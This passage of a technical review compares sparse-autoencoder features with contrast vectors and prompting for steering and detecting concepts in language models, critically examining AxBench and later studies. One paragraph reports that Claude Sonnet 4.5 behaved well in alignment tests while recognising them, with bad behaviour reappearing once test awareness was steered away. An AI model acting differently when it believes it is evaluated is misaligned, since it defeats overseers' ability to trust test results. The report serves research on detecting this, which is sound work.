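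## The head-to-head comparisons of 2025

At the end of 2024, the evidence on whether SAE features steered better than contrast vectors came from nine writing topics, seven hand-picked features and one company's problem with regular expressions. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that tested both kinds of vector, along with prompting and fine-tuning, on hundreds of concepts. Within two months, two more studies had compared SAEs with simpler tools for detecting concepts. SAEs did badly in all three studies, and the Google DeepMind team that had trained most of the SAEs tested gave SAE research a lower priority.

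### The AxBench test

The concepts came from labels that language models had written for features in the Gemma Scope SAEs, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They steered Google's instruction-tuned versions of these models.

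Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and each example was an instruction with a reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote positive replies that included the concept. The negative replies were ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself, and the same ones were used for every concept. The difference in means was computed from the activations at every token of these texts.

In the steering test, Gemma answered ten general instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens each. Steering was meant to bring in the concept without spoiling the answer, for example by making the model mention rental services while explaining natural selection. Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for each vector, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its scores on the other five.

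GPT-4o-mini also acted as the judge. It rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 score 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. In one example, the request was to explain natural selection and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. With a prompt, the model gave a sound explanation in a cheerful tone. The judge rated it 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With an SAE feature, the model wrote that natural selection was "a resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of everyone involved. The judge rated that reply 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2.

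The detection test used about 72 new texts per concept. Some were deliberately difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense, so a negative for mathematical roots might mention the roots of a plant. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

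### Two vectors beat the SAE, and none beat the prompt

The table shows averages over the four settings. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE feature, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Steering score | Win rate against SAE | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
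| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 45.8% | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 43.1% | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and LoReFT does so by training small edits to its activations at several layers. For the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction.

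Only two of the vector methods, ReFT-r1 and the difference in means, steered better than the SAE features, and every vector method did worse than prompting. (The win rates here come from the paper's table. Its main text gives 88.0 percent for ReFT-r1 and 61.6 percent for the difference in means, which do not match the results for the individual layers.)

The low averages also mean that most steered replies failed outright. A reply with no 0 among its three ratings scores at least 1, because the lowest ratings it can have are all 1s. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at least 76 percent of the replies steered with a difference in means got a 0 for the concept, the instruction or fluency. For SAE features the figure is at least 83 percent. The difference in means did better, but neither method was good enough to rely on for this task.

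Its lead also depended on the layer:

| Model and layer | Prompting | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |

At the earlier layer of each model, the difference in means scored almost 70 percent higher than the SAE feature. At the later layers it was only slightly ahead, and in the larger model it scored higher on 52.2 percent of concepts. Prompting worked much better in the larger model than in the smaller one, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, while the vectors gained little or nothing.

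### A vector trained to steer

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, was Wu and colleagues' own method. It learns a single vector w that has to do two jobs. To detect the concept, it gives each token the score ReLU(h·w). During training, it also steers the model with

h′ = h + m·w

where m is the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. If five tokens score 0, 4, 0, 2 and 1, and k is 2, then m is 3 and the method adds 3w at every token. Training adjusts w to make the positive replies more likely under this steering. A penalty on the remaining scores, here the 1, encourages the vector to respond to only a few tokens.

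After training, the method steers by adding a multiple of w, as with a difference in means, yet its average score was more than twice as high. Much of the weakness of the other vectors must therefore come from their direction, since adding one fixed vector at one layer can work considerably better than the results for the difference in means or the SAE feature suggest.

Training a vector on its effect was not enough to make it perform well. The supervised steering vector also learned to make the positive replies more likely, much as Subramani and colleagues had optimised vectors for single sentences, but it came last in the table. The set-up may partly explain this. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by how well each method detected ten concepts, even though this method learns only to steer. They also fixed the other vectors' length at 1 but could not do so for this one, because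 it then became hard to steer with.

### How fair was the comparison?

The SAE features did poorly partly because of their labels. If a label is wrong, the feature scores badly for failing to produce something it never represented. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a mislabelled Gemma Scope feature. It picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

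Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the 144 examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the original labels must have been poor guides, but steering did not improve. A feature that detects a concept well may have a different effect on the output, as Chalnev and colleagues had found with the names of months. Later researchers got better results by choosing features for their effects.

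Another disadvantage was that the SAEs for the smaller model came from its base version, which Google had not yet trained to follow instructions. This probably explains little of the gap, because the SAEs for the larger model came from the instruction-following version, and the difference in means had just as large a lead at that model's earlier layer.

The choice of concepts favoured SAEs in one respect. Each concept was listed because a feature in the dictionary supposedly represented it. Someone who starts with their own concept can't be sure of finding a matching feature, as Chalnev and colleagues discovered when they looked for one for London.

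The difference in means had handicaps too. The positive and negative texts were written by different models, so the vector must partly capture how GPT-4o-mini's writing differs from Gemma's. For a concept related to code, all the positive instructions were about code, compared with 15 percent of the negative ones, so the vector would also include code in general. Better-matched examples would probably have given better vectors.

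In the detection test, the same flaw helped every method that learned from the examples, since most of the cues were still there in the new texts. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to Gemma's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914, about as good as the best-chosen SAE feature and not far behind the difference in means. The detection scores therefore show that supervised methods do well on this dataset, but they are much weaker evidence of how well those methods find concepts inside the model. The difficult negatives reduced the problem somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

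LAT's score of 0.127 probably understates the method, because Wu and colleagues formed its pairs at random. About half of the pairs would therefore have contained two positives or two negatives, whose difference contains nothing systematic about the concept. Even in the mixed pairs, the topic of the instruction changed along with the concept. Zou and colleagues also sometimes used random pairs, but with a template that directed the model's attention to the concept.

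There is also some reason to doubt the judge. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts, then graded the results, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. One reply printed in the paper is about picnics, laughter and music and never mentions natural selection, yet it has a 0 for the cheerful concept and a 2 for following the instruction. (The reply printed before it has the same three ratings, so this could be a copying error.)

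None of these problems clearly reverses the ranking, and several of them put the difference in means at a disadvantage. A more serious limit is that the test covers working an unrelated topic into an answer, which is a strange thing to want from a model and suits prompting. The results may not carry over to traits such as sycophancy, or to behaviour that a model resists when someone asks for it.

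### What the two methods cost

Wu and colleagues also built difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 vectors for all of the roughly 16,000 concepts on their lists, which amounts to a labelled dictionary as large as a small SAE's. At the main experiments' price of $0.008 per concept, the examples would cost about $130.

Training the SAEs was a much larger project. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that Gemma Scope took about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. But this produced more than 400 SAEs, so each took less than 0.04 percent on average, and AxBench used only four of them.

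A fairer comparison is the amount of text the model has to read. The 144 examples for one concept come to roughly 17,000 tokens, while each Gemma Scope SAE needed at least 4 billion. An SAE therefore needs less text only for someone who wants more than 200,000 concepts from the same layer. This comparison leaves out the work of writing the examples, but also that of training the SAE on the collected activations and labelling its features.

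If a model has public SAEs, someone else has already trained them, and looking up a feature takes almost no compute. The difference in compute matters most for new or private models that don't have an SAE yet. Wu and colleagues also avoided the need for examples of each new concept by training a copy of Gemma-2-2B to turn a written description directly into a ReFT-r1 vector. For concepts it had not seen in training, these vectors scored 0.415 at layer 20 of the smaller model and 0.466 at layer 20 of the larger one. These scores are lower than those of vectors trained on examples, but more than twice those of the SAE features.

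### SAE features as detectors

A linear probe trained on thousands of raw activation values can easily fit accidental patterns in a small or messy dataset. If SAE features correspond to real concepts in the model, a classifier built from a few of them should be less prone to this error. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed from another.

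They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they passed the activation through the SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear classifier to those. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers that used the raw activation.

With so many methods and datasets, an SAE probe was bound to win somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best method for each task on one set of data and measured its accuracy on another. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates, to see what a practitioner would gain by having them. When there was plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

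They then tried four kinds of difficulty where SAEs ought to have had an advantage:

- as few as two training examples
- one class making up as little as 5 percent of the examples
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test texts of a different kind from the training texts

SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of them. (In the last two cases the selection procedure would not have been reliable, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

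A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The feature was interpretable, but it represented something narrower than its label suggested.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when the probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the standard probes still used only the last token. When the team let those probes use the whole text too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 percent.

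The most promising use of SAEs was finding mistakes in data. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where its output conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. Another feature showed that the AI-written texts in a dataset usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones tended to end with a space. Here too, ordinary logistic regression could expose both problems, although the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

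These results are only indirect evidence about steering, because a method can be good at detecting a concept and bad at steering with it. In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering. The results still weaken one of the main reasons for expecting SAE features to steer well, that training on huge amounts of data would yield cleaner directions than a few labelled examples could.

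### Google DeepMind changes priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test on a single safety-relevant task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

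A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit it and worked on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, so the SAE must have discarded some of the relevant information.

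Part of the problem was the SAEs' training data. The original SAEs for the chat model were trained on general text formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap between the single-feature probes and the linear probe. The SAEs that Wu and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B presumably had the same weakness, so newer SAEs might have scored somewhat better on AxBench.

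SAEs did help the team clean its data. An early version of the dataset had questions only among the harmless prompts, and an SAE feature for question marks revealed this. Correcting the dataset also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. As further evidence, they cited AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues, and a result in which SAEs did poorly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They thought the successes came mostly from niche problems with simple concepts, including the regular expressions. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

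### Were these the wrong tasks?

Sam Marks objected that probing experiments do not test the main claims made for SAEs. Even if an SAE broke every activation into clear concepts and left nothing out, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers in general become more robust when given fewer, more meaningful inputs, and showed that they do not. Marks thought interpretability researchers had often picked tasks where their methods had little chance of helping.

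Another reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that the team had started from a concept defined by people and supplied clean examples of it. A linear probe is close to ideal for that task. The SAE probe is also nearly linear but has less information to work with, and the model's own concept may differ subtly from the one in the dataset. The reader suggested that a fairer test would measure how well SAE features predict what the model will do.

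Marks's argument is convincing but limited. A member of the DeepMind team conceded that the choice of tasks could be better, but argued that a method justified on practical grounds should help with important tasks. A slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concept. Later evidence supports the suspicion that the problem lies in the SAEs themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features.

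Marks suggested a better kind of task, in which nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted concept. In one experiment, a classifier had to predict people's professions from their biographies, but gender and profession went together in all the training data, so no contrast between labelled groups could have separated them. Marks and colleagues removed the influence of gender by identifying the features related to it and switching them off. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which Marks accepted as a sign that the task had been easier than it seemed.

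The objection applies less well to AxBench, because SAE researchers had already demonstrated steering towards a named concept, and the benchmark's concepts came from SAE labels. Still, AxBench is limited as evidence about SAEs in general, because in every task the user knows in advance what to look for.

### "Pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind proposed a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wanted researchers to choose a practical goal and find a task on current models that measures progress towards it, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Researchers would start with simple methods, such as prompting, steering vectors and linear probes, and try more complicated ones only if those failed.

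The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given level of sparsity. Nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or what a better score would make possible. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. That year's results fit this distinction.

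Nanda's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed to behave perfectly in alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Some of the bad behaviour then reappeared. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did not improve on it.

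The example is more informative than AxBench in one way, because people had a real use for the result. Prompting was also not an obvious substitute, since telling a suspicious model that it is not in a test may not convince it. But this is a single case, and the team acknowledges that researchers have to check, as in all such experiments, that the model behaves differently because it no longer thinks it is in a test and not because the vector has disrupted something else.

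Some researchers disliked the wider argument. One, replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, warned that important scientific discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that hardly anyone could have predicted their uses. A 2026 critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore a model's internals rewards any technique that beats those methods, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. This is a reasonable worry about research that aims to explain models, but a weaker defence of SAEs as steering tools, since steering is meant to change what a model does and a vector that does this better with less compute is preferable.

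Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after Nanda's talk, it released Gemma Scope 2, a larger set of interpretability tools covering every size of its Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). Making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

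## The case for better-chosen sparse features, 2025 and 2026

AxBench matched every concept with one SAE feature. Researchers who defended SAEs argued that this was often the wrong feature, because a feature that detects a concept may not steer the model towards it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried better ways of choosing features and got scores well above those in AxBench. Most of these studies changed other things too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of features.

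### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track the text the model is given, from output features, which change the text it produces. They score each feature on both roles, starting from the 20 tokens that rank highest under the logit lens. This method applies the model's final step, which produces the token scores, directly to the feature's decoder vector. The resulting tokens are roughly the ones the feature would promote if no later layer interfered.

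To compute the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each where its activation peaks. The score is the share of these peak tokens that are on the list.

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers strongly amplify the feature. They find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

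(1 − r/V)·p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is this quantity minus its value without the amplification, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt. A token can have a large p only if it ranks near the top, where the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability itself. It takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU and needs no examples of the concept.

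Two features from Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. The first, in layer 8, has spellings of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. At low strength, the feature had no visible effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second feature, in layer 22, has forms of "hair" on its list. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess", and it repeated "hair" only when the strength was too high.

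Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, output scores tended to be high and input scores close to zero, and in the layers between, both were low. A few features scored high on both, but these tended to promote words associated with the top token rather than the token itself. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

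In their first steering test, they counted how often the listed tokens appeared in short steered texts. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the average count, from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. Keeping a random set of the same size made no significant difference. This test is close to circular, because the output score already measures whether amplifying the feature makes the listed tokens likely. AxBench is a better test because the judge compares the text with a written description of the concept.

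### How much the filter added

Arad and colleagues ran AxBench on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, first with all the features and then with only those above a minimum output score.

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
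| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Feature selection explains only part of the two- to threefold improvement they attribute to it, because scores rose considerably before they applied any filter. At layer 31, the rerun alone added 0.247 of the total gain of 0.330, or about three quarters. The filter did more at layer 20, where it added 0.253 of the 0.355 gain.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because the AI judge was unstable. Two other changes could matter more. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, and they combined the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's three ratings and then averages over replies. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over a concept's five test replies and then took the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower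 score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one reply has ratings of 2, 2 and 0 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores both replies 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and a score of 1.2.

Arad and colleagues took the rival methods' scores from the original AxBench paper rather than rerunning the methods. If the new set-up raised the score of unfiltered SAE features from 0.140 to 0.387, it might have raised the rival methods' scores too. The claim that filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, is therefore doubtful. For layer 20, they report that filtered features reached 90.7 percent of the best method's performance. That figure matches the ratio to LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the ratio to it is 86.7 percent.

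Another problem is that the filter removes concepts as well as features. Each concept in AxBench comes with one feature, so if the feature fails the filter, its concept drops out of the SAE's average. That average then covers only the concepts the SAE's features were most likely to handle well, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained under the strictest filter, but in their sample from all layers, a minimum of 0.01 already removed about 60 percent of the features.

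The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is more reliable because both used the same judge and scoring method. At layer 20, the strictest filter nearly doubled the score. A developer browsing a catalogue of features can therefore quickly discard many that would not steer. This helps less if the developer needs a particular concept and its only feature fails.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

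Jørgensen and Hansen thought the labels were the main problem. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as detecting a topic if the share passed a threshold. They then looked for the tag that best matched the posts each feature picked out. With their settings, the matching score works out as

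2t / (1 + t + 999f)

where t is the share of posts with the tag that the feature picks out, and f is the share of other posts that it picks out by mistake. The large number makes false alarms very costly. A feature that finds 80 percent of the baseball posts and 1 percent of the others scores 0.14, while one that finds only 40 percent of the baseball posts but 0.1 percent of the others scores 0.33. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that strictness helps because users often mention a topic without tagging it, so only posts that dwell on a topic are a reliable guide.

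They ran this on 11 forums, ignoring tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered by clamping each feature to its own value, which they chose using 20 instructions. They present the separate values as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also tuned each vector's coefficient individually, using fewer instructions.

On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and far better than AxBench's SAE features. This held at both layer 17 and layer 32, although the researchers had developed the method using only layer 32. Prompting still did better. The researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public set of SAEs.

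Jørgensen and Hansen also reran the SAE and prompting methods on 100 random labels from Neuronpedia, and the results were close to AxBench's, so their set-up probably doesn't inflate scores in general. But prompting scores also rose with the Stack Exchange tags, probably because "baseball" is easier to understand than a label such as "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but its score came from the original paper, with the original labels, so the near tie with LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks.

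The ratings for concept presence are more convincing because they compare features and prompts on the same labels. Prompts were much better than features at introducing the concept with the Neuronpedia labels, but this gap mostly closed with the Stack Exchange tags. Most of prompting's remaining lead must therefore come from fluency and following the instruction.

Their examples show uneven results. With an alcohol feature clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the response scored 1.5. With a China feature clamped, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing, and the response scored 0. The judge was sometimes too harsh, as when it gave a 0 for ornithology to a biography in which Walt Disney was a bird who grew up among finches. Jørgensen and Hansen call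 feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, which counts against the sharp division between reading and writing. Features chosen only because they were active on posts about a topic usually steered the model towards that topic. The output score may have added little because it is based on a single token after a neutral phrase. A feature for a broad topic could influence a whole answer without making any particular word likely at the start.

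### Does a sparser dictionary steer better?

AxBench used SAEs with fairly many features active at once, because those were the ones with labels on Neuronpedia. This may have mattered. Jørgensen and Hansen report that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found that more interpretable features tended to be somewhat better for steering, and that the relationship was strongest in very sparse SAEs of the type Gemma Scope uses.

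Jørgensen and Hansen used very sparse SAEs for their main results, with about 10 features active per token. When they repeated the experiment with less sparse SAEs, performance hardly changed. The sparsity of AxBench's SAEs therefore probably does not explain its poor results for SAE features.

They present this as a contrast with the earlier study, but both findings could be right. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly interpretability correlates with steering performance, not how well a sparse SAE's features steer overall. Jørgensen and Hansen had also selected features that clearly matched a topic, so they might have missed a difference among ordinary features.

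### Cleaning a contrast vector with an SAE

Other researchers started from contrast pairs and used an SAE to improve the result. In terms of the SAE's decoder vectors, the difference in means is

v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + Δ₃d₃ + … + (difference in average errors)

where Δᵢ is the average activation of feature i on the positive examples minus its average on the negative ones. A contrast vector is therefore already a mixture of SAE features. Some of them represent the wanted concept, and others happen to differ between the two groups. The hybrid methods keep or strengthen the features that look relevant.

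In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for features whose average activations differ a lot between the groups but whose activations vary little within each group. They multiply the activations of these features by a factor m, rebuild the model's activations, and then take the difference in means as usual. This adds (m − 1)·Δᵢdᵢ to the vector for each selected feature. Everything else stays in the vector but becomes relatively smaller. For example, suppose the original vector is (3,0,1), where the first number comes entirely from one selected feature and the third reflects text length. With m = 10, the new vector is (30,0,1), so text length makes up a much smaller part of it.

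Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much steering increased the share of replies that showed the wanted behaviour. Denoised difference-in-means vectors produced a larger increase than plain ones for all six concepts, but the gap was large only for political speech, where the increase was 36 percentage points compared with 20. For corrigibility, the figures were 30 and 28, and for the other four concepts the gap was 4 to 6 points. Each concept had only 50 prompts, so 2 points is a single prompt. The denoised method also has two extra settings, for which the researchers tried 35 combinations.

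*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that rankings based on contrast data miss useful features. SAEs often split one broad concept into several similar features, and such a ranking may put some of these near the top and others far down. Liu, Wang and Zou tested this by keeping the top 50 features and adding 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. Their method takes the highest-ranked features, adds the features with the most similar decoder vectors, and weights each of these neighbours according to its similarity.

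They tested this on three tasks: handling conflicts between sources of knowledge, changing sentiment and reducing toxicity. The table shows success rates in percent. The SAE rows use the features whose average activations differ most between the positive and negative examples.

| Model | Method | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unsteered | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 |
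| Llama-2-7B | CAA | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | SAE features | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | SAE features and neighbours | 68.6 | 62.7 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Unsteered | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CAA | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE features | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE features and neighbours | 59.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

This is some of the best evidence for SAEs in steering because it compares a plain contrast vector (CAA) with the SAE methods on the same models and tasks. On Llama-2-7B, the SAE features far outperformed CAA. Their advantage was much smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where CAA was slightly better on knowledge conflicts. Most of the improvement came from using selected SAE features, and adding the neighbours contributed at most 4.5 points.

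The gain in sentiment on Llama-2-7B came with a drop in fluency, from 4.37 with CAA to 3.95 with SAE features and their neighbours. When Liu and colleagues ranked the features by how much information they carried about the model's behaviour, fluency recovered most of the way, to 4.26, and success rose to 66.9 percent.

The selected features were sometimes hard to interpret. For reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, the top three had labels about creativity in art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. Only the fourth and fifth, for anger and vulgar language, were obviously related to the task. Someone searching the catalogue for toxicity would probably not have chosen the first three.

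### Matching how often features fire

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, from November 2026, replaces average activations with the probability that each feature is active at all. If a feature is active with probability p in one set of texts and q in another, the method measures the difference as

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It gives the amount of information that the feature provides about which set a text came from. If the feature is active 90 percent of the time in one set and 10 percent in the other, the result is 0.53 bits. If it is equally common in both, the result is 0.

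The method then builds a vector by adding features one at a time. At each step, it picks the feature that would bring the activity of the whole dictionary closest to its activity on the target texts. This accounts for the effect of each added decoder vector on other features' activity. A separate limit excludes features that would move the activity too far from its activity on a broader reference set.

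The main test was to make a model ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. Steering at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B produced the intended type 80 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the type. The range was 60 to 99.5 percent for denoised concept vectors at the same layer and 26 to 100 percent for prompting. Steering beat prompting on five of the seven types.

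These are the best results over a range of coefficients and other settings, while prompting was not tuned comparably. The prompt did worst on questions about the scope of a claim, possibly because it was poorly worded. The main experiments also have no plain contrast vector as a baseline, so they do not show how much the SAE contributed.

### Images and robots

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, November 2026) tested how selectively SAE features steer DINOv3, an image model. DINOv3 has a vector for each small patch of an image and another that summarises the whole image. The researchers trained one SAE on the patches and one on the summary vector. They chose a feature of the summary, such as one related to the colour of a bird's neck, and tried to change it by altering the patches.

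After each change, the researchers turned the patches back into an image and ran it through DINOv3 again. They measured selectivity as the change in the chosen feature divided by the average change in the others, so a value of 1 means the chosen feature changed only as much as the average of the others. A contrast vector, computed from images where the feature was high and images where it was low, had a selectivity close to 1 and barely affected the feature. A weighted combination of patch features was consistently more selective.

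This comparison favours the SAE because the target property was an SAE feature. The weighted combination, unlike the contrast vector, also used the gradient, which shows how the chosen feature would respond to small changes in each patch of a particular image.

The comparison with steering directly along the gradient is a fairer test of sparsity. At a low strength, the raw gradient had the larger effect on the chosen feature, even after converting to an image and back. At three times that strength, it initially raised the feature by 342.5, but after the conversion the feature was 18.5 lower than at the start. The combination of patch features raised it by only 99.8, but 33.9 of that remained after the conversion. Gu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that SAE directions made strong edits more stable, but weaker evidence that they are better than contrast vectors in general.

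*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared CAA with SAE steering on models that control robots. SAE steering had the higher average success rate in six of seven combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of long kitchen tasks, for example, one model succeeded 43 percent of the time without steering, 47 percent with CAA and 60 percent with SAE features.

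Miao and colleagues' own method did better than both in all seven combinations and reached 80 percent on the kitchen tasks. It uses recordings of successful and failed attempts but no SAE. It finds the many directions along which activations vary in each group, then preserves those prominent in successes but not in failures and weakens the others, rather than adding a single vector. CAA's main limitation on these tasks may therefore have been its use of a single direction, which more contrast data or an SAE would not necessarily fix.

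### What is still unsupervised?

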